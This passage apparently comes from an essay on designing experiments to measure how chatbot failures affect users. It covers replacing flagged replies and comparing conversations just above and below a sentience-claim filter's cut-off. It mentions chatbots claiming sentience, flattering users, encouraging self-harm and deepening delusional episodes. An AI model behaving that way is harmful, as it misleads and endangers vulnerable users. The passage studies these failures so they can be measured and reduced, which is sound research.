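Replacing one claim may also have less effect than preventing all of them. If the user has asked the chatbot to play a conscious character, it may repeat the claim in its next reply. In another group, researchers could also replace every later claim, to measure the effect of the policy a company might adopt.

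Mehta and colleagues rule out an experiment that would produce long delusional episodes in people. Replacing detected failures at random avoids creating new ones, but the company would still knowingly send some of them to users. That would be indefensible for encouragement of self-harm and may be hard to justify for sentience claims sent to someone in crisis. The company could restrict the experiment to milder failures, such as flattery, and replace all others immediately.

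If a filter replaces every reply that scores at least 7 out of 10 for claiming sentience, conversations with scores just below and just above the cut-off should be similar in other respects. Comparing their later endorsements would estimate the effect of borderline claims without sending any reply that the filter would block, although a blatant claim might have a much stronger effect. The detector would need finer scores than whole numbers, because a reply that scores 6 may differ considerably from one that scores 7.
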